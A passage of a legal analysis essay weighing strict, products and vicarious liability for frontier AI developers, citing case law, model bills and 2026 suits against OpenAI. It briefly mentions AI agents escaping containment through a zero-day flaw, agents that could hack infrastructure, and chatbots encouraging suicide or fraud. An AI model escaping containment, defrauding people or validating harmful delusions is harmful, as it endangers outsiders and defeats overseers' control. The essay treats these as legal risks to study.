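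No Restatement attaches a number to "highly significant". Suppose a careful release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, which a judge might well consider highly significant. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to one death every ten years, and plenty of ordinary industries cause more deaths than that. Nobody has enough data to choose confidently between the two estimates, so the judge would have to rely heavily on expert opinion.

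The risk must also be one of physical harm. Porcaro, who favors strict liability, admits that this is an obstacle because many cyberattacks cause financial loss or expose data without injuring anyone. He thinks courts could stretch the doctrine, especially where an attack has physical effects. They would have to stretch it much less for a plaintiff whose hospital lost power than for a company that had its files copied by a runaway agent.

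A training run on isolated computers can hardly injure an outsider until the developer connects the model to other systems or releases it, or someone steals it. A judge could reasonably compare such a run to manufacturing dynamite rather than to blasting. The comparison is weaker if the developer trains agents on live systems, but a careful developer can limit that danger. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report, which Ramakrishnan cites, that it was not then using the extremely long or real-world tasks that might reward a model for seeking power.

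Internal deployment exposes outsiders more directly if agents can reach other people's systems. A developer would argue, following Posner in *Indiana Harbor*, that better containment would prevent escapes and that negligence law can deal with poor containment. A possible answer comes from Weil's account of the Hugging Face incident, in which the models got out through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers did not know about and so had not fixed. A model good enough at finding such flaws can defeat precautions that would contain ordinary software.

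This answer is persuasive only if stronger containment would have been impractical. A developer can disconnect a test computer completely, and if the cost would have been reasonable, the plaintiff has a negligence case. The argument for strict liability is better when the agents need outside connections to do useful work.

### Criminals, gun sellers and blasters

The test in Section 20 covers only the risk that remains when all actors take reasonable care. Read literally, it excludes deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon, because the terrorist is not taking reasonable care. Misuse is one of the main dangers that developers have promised to guard against.

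*Yukon Equipment*, in which thieves blew up stored explosives, is consistent with the literal reading. Explosives can go off by accident even when everyone handles them carefully, so they are abnormally dangerous even without the risk of theft. Whether the thieves' crime excused the companies that stored the explosives was a separate question. A model might qualify in the same way if it could malfunction and hack into a water plant by itself. A plaintiff could then argue that a criminal who used the model to attack a water plant had caused the same kind of harm. But a model that is dangerous only because it answers terrorists' questions would not qualify under that reading.

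Plaintiffs have a stronger argument in the many states that use the six factors, because factor (c) does not mention care by all actors. Even in those states, a court could follow *Burkett*, the Oregon handgun case, and disregard dangers that come only from misuse.

Developers whose models are stolen could also cite *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which a man had shot someone with his parents' gun. North Carolina's highest court held that owners of a legal but dangerous item are not automatically liable when someone else takes it and commits a crime. A suit over stolen weights might therefore depend on whether the judge thought the weights were more like a household gun or 80,000 pounds of explosives. The explosives are the better comparison for the most capable models.

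Ramakrishnan's strongest doctrinal objection is the rule that usually protects sellers from this kind of strict liability. The rule is a serious problem for claims over open-weight releases, where someone other than the developer runs the model. The objection is weaker for closed releases because the developer produces every answer on computers it owns or rents, so it resembles a blasting contractor who sets off charges where customers ask. Internal deployment involves no sale or distribution.

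Weil distinguishes AI from guns differently. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that block criminal uses but not legitimate ones. This is a good reason to expect more of AI developers than of gun makers, but it supports negligence better than strict liability, because the more effective the safeguards are, the less risk remains after reasonable care.

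Porcaro's version largely avoids the seller problem because it targets the company hosting a model and the person using it. He suggests that both might be strictly liable for harm that results from testing or using the model. Unlike a seller who is no longer involved, they take part in the activity. But a cloud company may know little about what its customers are running, and the user may be unable to pay damages.

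In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) rejects the argument that open-weight developers deserve protection because they give their models away. He compares it to the discredited rule that charities could not be sued for the harm they did, and argues that public benefits do not excuse a lack of due care. His argument would leave open-weight developers subject to negligence claims, but it would not overcome the rule protecting sellers from strict liability.

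### Common usage

Only a few companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI chatbots. Whether frontier AI is in common usage therefore depends on whether the judge defines the activity as training the models or using them.

Training frontier models looks uncommon because only a few specialized engineers do it, as with the exterminators in *Luthringer*. Developers would prefer a comparison to electricity transmission, which the Restatement treats as common because it serves nearly everyone. That comparison fits a closed release quite well, since the service reaches the general public and many of the people exposed to its risks also benefit from it. It does not fit internal deployment, because outsiders receive no service from the agent that might harm them.

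Developers can expect some sympathy from judges on this point. Shavell (2018) found that courts interpret common activities so broadly that very few activities would clearly count as uncommon. Comparing tort law across countries, he also found that only the United States limits strict liability to uncommon activities. A judge who described the activity as "developing software" would probably end the case, so a plaintiff would need a narrower description, such as "operating agents that can break into computer systems". *Siegler* offers some support because the court there described the activity just as narrowly.

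Ramakrishnan expects the plaintiff's position to weaken as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. He cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within eighteen months. If Clark is right, people around the world will be able to download such a model by late 2027.

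If these models spread, running a powerful hacking model could become common, as flying did before *Crosby*. Training one would probably remain uncommon even if fifty companies did it, since many contractors use explosives and courts still treat blasting as uncommon. Ramakrishnan's argument therefore weakens claims over deployment more than claims over training, although training creates the least direct risk.

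### Weighing the six factors

A court that used the Second Restatement would weigh these considerations together, along with the place where the activity happens and its value to the community. For a highly capable model, the factors support strict liability roughly as follows:

| Factor | Training | Internal deployment | Closed release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) High risk of some harm | Weak on isolated computers | Strong for agents that can reach outside systems | Moderate | Strong if users can misuse the model |
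| (b) Great harm likely if something goes wrong | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| (c) Risk remains despite care | Weak on isolated computers | Strong if the model can defeat containment | Disputed | Strong, because users can remove safeguards |
| (d) Not in common usage | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate, and likely to weaken |
| (e) Unsuitable place | Little weight | Depends on network access | Little weight | Little weight |
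| (f) Danger outweighs value | Weak | Depends on the task | Weak for most uses | Disputed |

Factor (e) might matter if the judge treated a computer network as a place. Testing a hacking agent on a computer that can reach the internet, rather than on an isolated one, is like drilling for oil in a crowded part of Los Angeles rather than in the countryside.

Factor (f) favors developers. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. He is probably right about ordinary chatbots. But the judge should consider the value of the particular activity, and the usefulness of chatbots does not prove that testing a hacking agent with reduced safeguards is worth the danger. The developer would reply that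 such tests help it discover dangers before release.

Open-weight release is harder to judge under factor (f). Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 statement by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that security experts generally believe open security tools help defenders more than attackers. He leaves open whether the same will be true of powerful AI models.

On these factors, internal deployment is the best candidate for strict liability. The developer carries on the activity itself, few other companies do anything similar, and the people at risk have not chosen to take part. Open-weight release may leave more risk even when the developer takes reasonable care, but the rule for sellers makes the claim harder to win. A strict liability claim would therefore have the best chance against a developer whose own agent escaped and caused physical harm.

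### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities only

A narrower rule would impose strict liability only when the harm resulted from a capability that made the model's release abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan considers this rule after criticizing general strict liability for misuse. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model makes e-mail more efficient and so helps a criminal send malicious software to many more computers. Holding the developer liable in either case would penalize it simply for building something useful.

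The narrower rule would avoid these results. Ramakrishnan accepts that the ability to design or make new pathogens autonomously could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous, while the ability to send e-mail efficiently could not. Existing doctrine has a similar limit. The blasting company in *Foster* was not strictly liable for the loss caused by frightening minks, and a developer would likewise not be strictly liable for harm that resulted from a model teaching programming unusually well.

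Other versions depend on the type of attack or how the criminal got the model. *Some underrated reasons* describes a proposal for strict liability when AI is used in harmful attacks on critical infrastructure or with certain high-risk weapons. It also reports that the research group LPP recommended strict liability for the malicious use of stolen systems and openly released weights. These boundaries are easier to apply, since a court can usually establish whether someone attacked a power grid or stole a model. But a rule for all openly released weights would also cover the programming lesson unless the rule was also limited by capability.

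Ramakrishnan objects that dangerous capabilities have no clear boundary. He compares three abilities:

- carrying out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure autonomously, with the potential to kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage;
- finding security flaws in sophisticated code;
- finding security flaws in simple code.

Even if the autonomous attack clearly counts as abnormally dangerous, a court would still have to decide whether the two kinds of flaw-finding do. Finding flaws in sophisticated code is an important part of many attacks, but programmers also need to do it to repair their own software. Ramakrishnan argues that the three abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create. A judge would therefore have to consider how much caution each release required and what justified it, which courts already do more openly under negligence law.

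A judge could apply strict liability to autonomous attacks and leave flaw-finding to negligence. The boundary would be somewhat arbitrary, but courts can accept that. In *Siegler*, a trailer full of gasoline differed from a car's tank partly in quantity. The judge would still weigh risks, but only once for the whole category, and later victims would not have to prove that each developer had been careless.

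Causation could be a worse problem, because strict liability is meant to avoid disputes about reasonable care but could lead to disputes about which of a model's capabilities caused the harm. Suppose a criminal asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, writes the rest of the attack himself and kills a patient. The model could have carried out the entire attack, but the criminal never used that ability. The patient's family would have to prove negligence unless finding flaws also counted as abnormally dangerous. If the criminal ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the family might never find out which parts of the attack the model had performed.

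Ramakrishnan also thinks the case for the narrower rule will weaken as dangerous capabilities spread. When many attackers already have strong hacking models, releasing another one openly may help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would not account for that benefit. His argument is more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons. Programmers can often fix a software flaw soon after a model finds it, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer.

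The narrower rule would leave most AI injuries to other law, because a chatbot can encourage a suicide or give a patient a wrong diagnosis without having an abnormally dangerous capability. Some scholars would welcome that limit. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), for instance, opposes blanket strict liability for AI harms, although it acknowledges that the difficulty of proving fault makes such a rule tempting.

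### How a statute could settle the question

A legislature could bypass the doctrinal obstacles by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the model bill for state lawmakers, would do this for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The threshold is in brackets so that each state can choose its own figure. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

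- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries could come from a single event or accumulate over twelve months, and the cumulative count could produce odd results. If a company's chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year, each family could apparently rely on strict liability, but none could if the total were 99. A family deciding whether to sue could not easily find out the total. The infrastructure provision has no minimum amount of damage and does not require physical injury, so it could cover losses that section 20 leaves out.

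The bill would prevent a developer from defending itself by proving that it took reasonable care or by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Contracts could not force victims into arbitration or make other companies cover the developer's liability. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. The developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, but independent companies that only used, hosted or resold it would be exempt, as would its users and accredited universities. Victims could still sue the exempt parties under other laws.

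The bill does not expressly address crimes that third parties commit using a model. Its supporters clearly mean to cover misuse, because Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) lists helping someone make a biological weapon as an example of catastrophic harm. But a developer could argue that a terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths. A provision stating that a third party's crime is no defense would remove most of the doubt.

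Open-weight developers would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of a released model for five years. It is also unclear whether this rule replaces the general one, which covers all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, without a five-year limit or any mention of foreseeability. If it does, open-weight developers would have more protection than closed ones, even though they cannot recall a dangerous model.

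The catastrophic threshold also might not always apply. According to the institute's summary, frontier development is ultrahazardous only when it causes catastrophic harm, but the bill declares the activity abnormally dangerous without that limit. The bill also preserves other common-law claims, so someone injured in a smaller accident could argue that the declaration entitled her to ordinary common-law strict liability. To exclude such claims, lawmakers would need to put the threshold in the declaration.

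Other legislators have considered the opposite approach. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI backed an Illinois bill in April 2026 that would limit lawsuits over harms of a similar size. To qualify, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer that was merely negligent could apparently qualify. Victims of the same disaster could then win without proving fault in a state that adopted the institute's bill, but lose in a state that adopted the Illinois bill even if they proved negligence.

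## Products liability and vicarious liability

If a judge doesn't accept that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous, a plaintiff has two other ways to avoid proving that the developer was negligent. She can argue that the model was a defective product, or that the developer is vicariously liable for the model's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's torts. Courts are already hearing the product argument in suits over chatbots, but the vicarious liability argument is still mainly a scholarly proposal.

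### What makes a product defective

Modern products liability dates largely from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). A piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit William Greenman on the forehead, and the California Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to prove the manufacturer was negligent. Courts now distinguish defects in manufacturing, design and warnings, and liability is much stricter for some of these than for others.

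A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. If one soda bottle in a million leaves the factory with a hairline crack and explodes, the bottler must pay for the injury however good its inspections were. This rule is truly strict, but it fits models badly because every copy of a model's weights is normally identical. A corrupted copy might have a manufacturing defect. But if a model encourages suicide because of how the developer trained it, every copy has the same fault, and a court would probably treat the complaint as a design defect claim.

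Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the first, the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, however careful the manufacturer was. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Anyone knows that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but few people know exactly how its wheel should behave in a crash. By the same reasoning, the test fits a chatbot that urges a child to kill himself better than one that misses a rare drug interaction.

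Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. The test is close to the negligence calculation, but the burden of proof can differ. The Third Restatement requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, the plaintiff must prove only that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. If the evidence about a safer chatbot were evenly balanced, she would win in California and lose under the Restatement. Florida's highest court rejected the Restatement's requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test.

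Failure-to-warn claims also resemble negligence, because a manufacturer generally has to warn only about dangers it knew of or could have discovered. A warning must also have been able to prevent the injury. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge found that sufficient at that stage. A warning to users would do little to protect a stranger whom one of them later attacked.

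| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Would proof of reasonable care help the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its intended design | No |
| Design defect, consumer expectations | It was less safe than ordinary consumers expect | No |
| Design defect, risk-utility | Its risks outweighed its benefits (in California, the manufacturer must prove the opposite) | Usually, because the jury weighs similar evidence |
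| Failure to warn | The manufacturer did not adequately warn of a known or knowable danger | Often, if it shows that nobody could have discovered the danger |

Ramakrishnan thinks even the strict tests partly reflect ideas about negligence. Cracked bottles and shockingly unsafe products usually result from someone's carelessness, and these tests in effect make that inference conclusive. They work much like the malfunction rule he proposes for negligence, except that a developer could not avoid liability by proving it had been careful.

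### Is a chatbot a product?

These tests apply only to products. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, but it includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used similarly enough. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the complaint was about the book's contents. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot that misidentified a mushroom would fit either description, as a source of wrong information or as software that failed to do its job.

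Judge Anne Conway faced this problem in *Garcia* in May 2025. The mother objected to what the chatbot's characters had told her son about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it.

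In this ruling, Conway let the product claims proceed over the app's design. On speech, she wrote only that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. Two accounts of the ruling conflict, and neither is quite right. *Judge* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reported that the chatbot was a product and that its outputs were not protected speech. An early 2026 Mondaq article, written from a defense perspective, says the question of whether it was a product remained open. The case settled before an appeals court could review her reasoning.

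Conway also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The mother alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model and that the app depended on Google's computing infrastructure. If other courts agree, a developer that supplies a model for another company's app could face product claims along with the app's owner.

Conway's distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to a model's general tendencies. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a tendency to agree with whatever the user says, which plaintiffs call sycophancy, appears only in the model's words. Her treatment of human mannerisms suggests that such a tendency can still count as design. That seems right, because a developer can make a model less agreeable without banning any particular idea.

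Other courts have disagreed about similar software. In decisions cited by Ramakrishnan, a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a federal judge in California did the same for certain features of social media platforms in 2023. A California state judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them to continue. Congress could settle the matter for certain AI systems by passing the proposed AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products, according to Mondaq.

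### Private suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI for negligence and for strict liability based on defective design and inadequate warnings. Mondaq reported in early 2026 that the court had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation. *Raine* is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court ordered twelve cases coordinated in February 2026. Coordination puts the cases before one judge but does not decide whether the claims are valid.

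The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the motion that led to the order. The motion discussed eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four plaintiffs also allege negligence per se, claiming that OpenAI violated California's criminal law against deliberately helping or encouraging suicide. That theory could be difficult to establish because the crime requires a deliberate act, and OpenAI may have tried to prevent the chatbot's behavior.

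OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". Service providers are normally liable only for negligence, so this argument could defeat the strict liability claims. Even if a court accepted it, the plaintiffs could still pursue negligence, as plaintiffs did in the California social media cases. National Law Review therefore goes too far in saying that the argument would be dispositive if accepted.

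ChatGPT resembles a service in some ways, since it runs on OpenAI's computers and the company can update it or suspend a user at any time. But a lawyer or plumber adapts his work to each client, while OpenAI supplies the same few models to a vast number of people, and no employee takes part in an ordinary conversation. The usual reasons for products liability apply well to this mass distribution, because the company knows far more about the dangers than its customers do and can spread the cost of injuries among those customers.

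If the strict liability claims survive, the parties will probably argue about alternative designs. Mondaq lists some that plaintiffs have proposed, including firmly refusing to discuss self-harm and automatically ending a conversation during a crisis. Developers may reply that nobody can trace a particular answer to a specific piece of programming. A plaintiff does not need to trace it if she can show that an added feature would have stopped the conversation.

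She may also be able to use OpenAI's later improvements as evidence. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats, in August 2026. California generally does not let plaintiffs use later safety measures to prove negligence, but the California Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The version for teenagers could therefore help the plaintiffs show that a safer design was feasible, even if the jury could not treat it as evidence that OpenAI was negligent.

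First County Bank's suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams later joined the coordinated proceeding. Her son's estate had sued separately in federal court, and OpenAI argued that the judge had to dismiss or suspend that case because the two suits overlapped. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others was a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. His ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product.

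In federal suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, OpenAI argued on October 21, 2026, that ChatGPT was not a product and that the company was not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on November 25 OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The argument about factual information is strong under *Winter*, but it would be weaker if the chat logs showed that the model had encouraged the attack or failed to respond to obvious signs of what the gunman was planning.

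### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in what he called the first such suit by a state. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) describes ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and violations of the state's consumer-protection act. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists design defect and failure to warn among the claims.

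Under the strict liability counts, Florida would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, though the failure-to-warn claim would only partly remove that burden. National Law Review emphasizes that strict liability does not require proof that OpenAI meant to cause harm, but this is also true of negligence.

OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the motion would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, or misrepresenting the chatbot as safe or as having human attributes. OpenAI replied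 that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

The proposed ban on developing models goes well beyond products liability, which compensates people for injuries from products that companies have already distributed. The motion relies instead on the consumer-protection act. Tom's Hardware notes that the act provides for injunctions effective throughout Florida, so a state judge probably could not use it to control training elsewhere.

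On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports. Each state sued in its own courts. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* says the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. They want civil penalties, damages and a court order forbidding OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

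These claims do not depend on ChatGPT being a product. A consumer-protection case mainly concerns what the company told the public, and a public nuisance case concerns how its conduct affected the community. OpenAI could therefore convince a court that ChatGPT is a service and still face large penalties. Such suits can also end in large settlements without clarifying the law. Arab News reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media.

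### Sharkey's case for products liability

Ramakrishnan calls Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI. In a 2024 article, she uses medical devices as a model. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many devices before companies sell them, but some dangers appear only in use, and lawsuits can reveal them. Sharkey thinks products liability can likewise reveal dangers in AI systems that change after release, while regulators develop better ways to monitor them.

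Her argument works well for a chatbot with millions of users, because many similar injuries can reveal a fault that no individual user would recognize. But medical device companies also have to satisfy a regulator, and frontier developers face no comparable review. Safety would therefore depend more on lawsuits, which usually begin only after someone has been hurt.

In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin predicted that lawsuits over highly automated cars would turn into costly disputes about obscure engineering failures. They proposed a separate rule requiring manufacturers to pay for bodily injuries arising from the cars' operation, whether or not the cars were defective. That boundary is workable for cars because courts can easily recognize a crash. Injuries that "arise from" a general-purpose model would be much harder to define, since the same model can write code for a power company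 and advise a depressed teenager.

### Harm without a sale

Products liability covers only the sale or commercial distribution of a product, so much of what frontier developers do falls outside it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an employee who steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill people. The developer never sold or distributed the model, so the victims have no products liability claim, but they can still sue the developer for negligence in guarding it. Florida's highest court recognized a similar duty in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about a man killed with anthrax. It ruled that an organization that possesses anthrax must take reasonable care to prevent others from stealing it and using it to kill.

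The same gap appears when a developer gives a model to a government agency or an outside tester and a spy intercepts it. Such transfers already happen. According to a news report that Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI staff with an armed escort carried a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

Internal deployment involves no sale either. Suppose a developer keeps a model for its own use as a sales agent on internet message boards. While promoting the company's chatbots, the agent validates a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. If the same model had been a commercial chatbot, the brother might have had a product claim. Instead, he must rely on negligence, even though he had no more control over the danger than if the developer had sold the model.

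Open-weight releases are harder to classify. The Restatement covers companies that give products away to promote another commercial activity, so a company that releases a free model to increase demand for its paid services might count as a distributor, though a company with no commercial motive almost certainly would not. Fewer releases may fall outside products liability than Ramakrishnan's examples suggest, because the companies that can afford to train frontier models usually have a commercial reason for releasing them. A university or charity would have a much better argument that products liability does not apply.

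Courts have already extended products liability to companies that lease products, and they could extend it to other transactions that are not sales. But everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. If products liability covered free releases regardless of motive, a hobbyist who built a defective open-weight model into an app could be liable alongside the model's developer. Courts could exempt hobbyists like this, but Ramakrishnan worries that each exception would make the law less predictable.

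### Finished products and company procedures

Even when a developer has sold its model, a jury deciding a design claim may focus on the wrong thing. Ramakrishnan compares two California jury instructions. Under the negligence instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, while under the design instruction they consider the gravity and likelihood of harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of an alternative design.

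The design instruction makes sense if the developer used the system prompt, a model's standing instructions, to tell the model to please the user. It makes less sense if the prompt was sound but training produced a hidden dangerous tendency that better testing would have revealed, because nobody designed that tendency and the complaint is that the company released the model without testing it adequately.

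Products liability fits even less well when employees are supposed to review suspicious requests. If they miss a criminal planning a cyberattack, the model may have no defect. Many developers use a separate model to detect misuse. If that model fails, whether the commercial product was defective could depend on how the company had connected the two, although the victim's injury would be the same either way. In a negligence case, the jury could simply decide whether the monitoring as a whole was reasonable.

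Sharkey replies that a plaintiff can use a developer's decisions about training data and testing as evidence in a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks the focus on design can still distort their significance. In many states a plaintiff can bring negligence and product claims together, which reduces the problem. But a weak product claim can damage a good negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if a vehicle's design was not defective, the manufacturer could not have been negligent in designing it.

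Products liability also grew out of concern for consumers, but a frontier model can endanger people who never use it. California has allowed injured bystanders to bring product claims since 1969, though the consumer-expectations test still fits their claims poorly. In the Oklahoma City bombing case, the appeals court rejected the product claim partly because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. The victims were not farmers, and a farmer's expectations had little to do with whether the company should have made its fertilizer harder to turn into a bomb. A court could make the same mistake with a biology model that worked as its scientific users expected but also helped a terrorist.

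These objections are more serious for misuse and internal failures than for a case such as *Raine*, where the plaintiffs criticize how a consumer chatbot was designed to behave. A court could allow product claims there without treating them as a replacement for negligence. Ramakrishnan accepts that this may be the right result. His strongest point is that products liability alone cannot cover frontier development.

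### Treating a model like an employee

Vicarious liability would not require a sale. In 2020, Anat Lior proposed extending to AI the rule that employers are liable for their employees' torts. The people and companies behind an AI system would be liable when it did something that would be a tort if a legal person did it.

Vicarious liability would help a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent, who has no good claim under existing negligence law. She would only need to show that the agent did something that would be fraud if a human did it, and that it was acting for the developer.

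The second requirement, that the tort fall within the scope of employment, would often be difficult to meet. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who sends an agent online to buy party supplies. While shopping, the agent starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him. An employer would usually not be liable if an employee did this for his own purposes, so the stranger might recover nothing. If a court did find the fraud within the scope of employment, it would have to decide whether the agent was working for the developer or the user. Making the user pay would be harsh, since she only asked for party supplies and could not have known about the danger.

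Open-weight models fit the comparison to employees even less well. Once someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, it no longer works for its developer in any ordinary sense. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that gives a young man job training. The charity is not liable as his employer if he later commits a tort while working for someone else.

Vicarious liability could also distort a developer's choice of safeguards. Suppose a company can either train its model to refuse suspicious requests for hacking help or verify users' identities before giving them access to a more permissive version. If liability depended on whether the model itself had behaved reasonably, the company would have a reason to prefer refusals, even if verification prevented more attacks.

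Ramakrishnan illustrates the same problem with a user who reveals suicidal thoughts to one of a company's models. A week later, the user asks a different model on the same website about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second model had no access to the earlier conversation, so its answer may have been reasonable. The company should arguably have connected the two conversations, but a rule based only on the second model's conduct would not cover that failure. The victim would need an ordinary negligence claim against the company.

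### What would make a machine negligent

A court can decide whether an agent did something like fraud or theft by looking at what it was trying to achieve. Deciding whether a model was negligent is harder because a diagnostic model, for example, may produce an answer without any reasoning that a court could understand and call careless.

One solution is for courts to compare an AI system's performance with a suitable baseline. Ramakrishnan cites versions of this approach from Mihailis Diamantis and Ryan Abbott. For example, a self-driving car might count as negligent if it crashed more often than human drivers. Abbott adds that once AI is safer than people and a practical substitute for them, it should also set the standard for human conduct.

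This avoids having to look inside the model, but averages can give the wrong answer in individual cases. Suppose doctors miss a certain cancer in 6 of every 100 patients who have it, and a model misses it in 4. The developer would win under a simple comparison of miss rates, but one of those four patients may have had an obvious tumor that any competent doctor would have noticed. A doctor could not excuse that mistake by pointing to a good record with other patients.

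The comparison also becomes circular as professionals adopt the technology. If nearly all doctors rely on the model's answers, their error rate will approach its rate of 4 in 100. The model will then meet the professional standard almost automatically, even if its developer could easily have made it better.

Choosing a baseline is difficult for general-purpose models. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, an AI assistant that runs a whole house malfunctions and burns it down. No human occupation is similar enough to provide a sensible accident rate. The court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but it would have to decide whether to include those with different underlying models, more computing power or different tools. Each choice could change the result, and none is obviously correct. A baseline is therefore much more useful for tasks such as driving or reading X-rays, which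 many people perform and for which there are records of their mistakes.

A narrower rule could make developers vicariously liable only for conduct that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it. This would avoid the baseline problem and help the defrauded customer. Ramakrishnan still prefers his new duty within negligence, partly because it could also reach testing firms and data suppliers whose gross carelessness contributed to the fraud, though nobody would call them the agent's employer. But vicarious liability would let the customer recover from the developer even if the developer had taken every reasonable step to prevent the fraud.

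## How each rule changes what developers build, release and test

A developer that must pay for harm even when it was careful may release fewer models or restrict what they can do. Weil thinks this would be an improvement, because negligence lets developers impose too much risk on other people. Ramakrishnan fears that developers would also give up projects that do more good than harm. Their disagreement draws on an economic model that separates how carefully a company acts (its care level) from how much of a risky activity it does (its activity level).

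### The care and activity model

Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In the standard model that grew out of his work, society wants to maximize:

b(z) − z[x + p(x)h]

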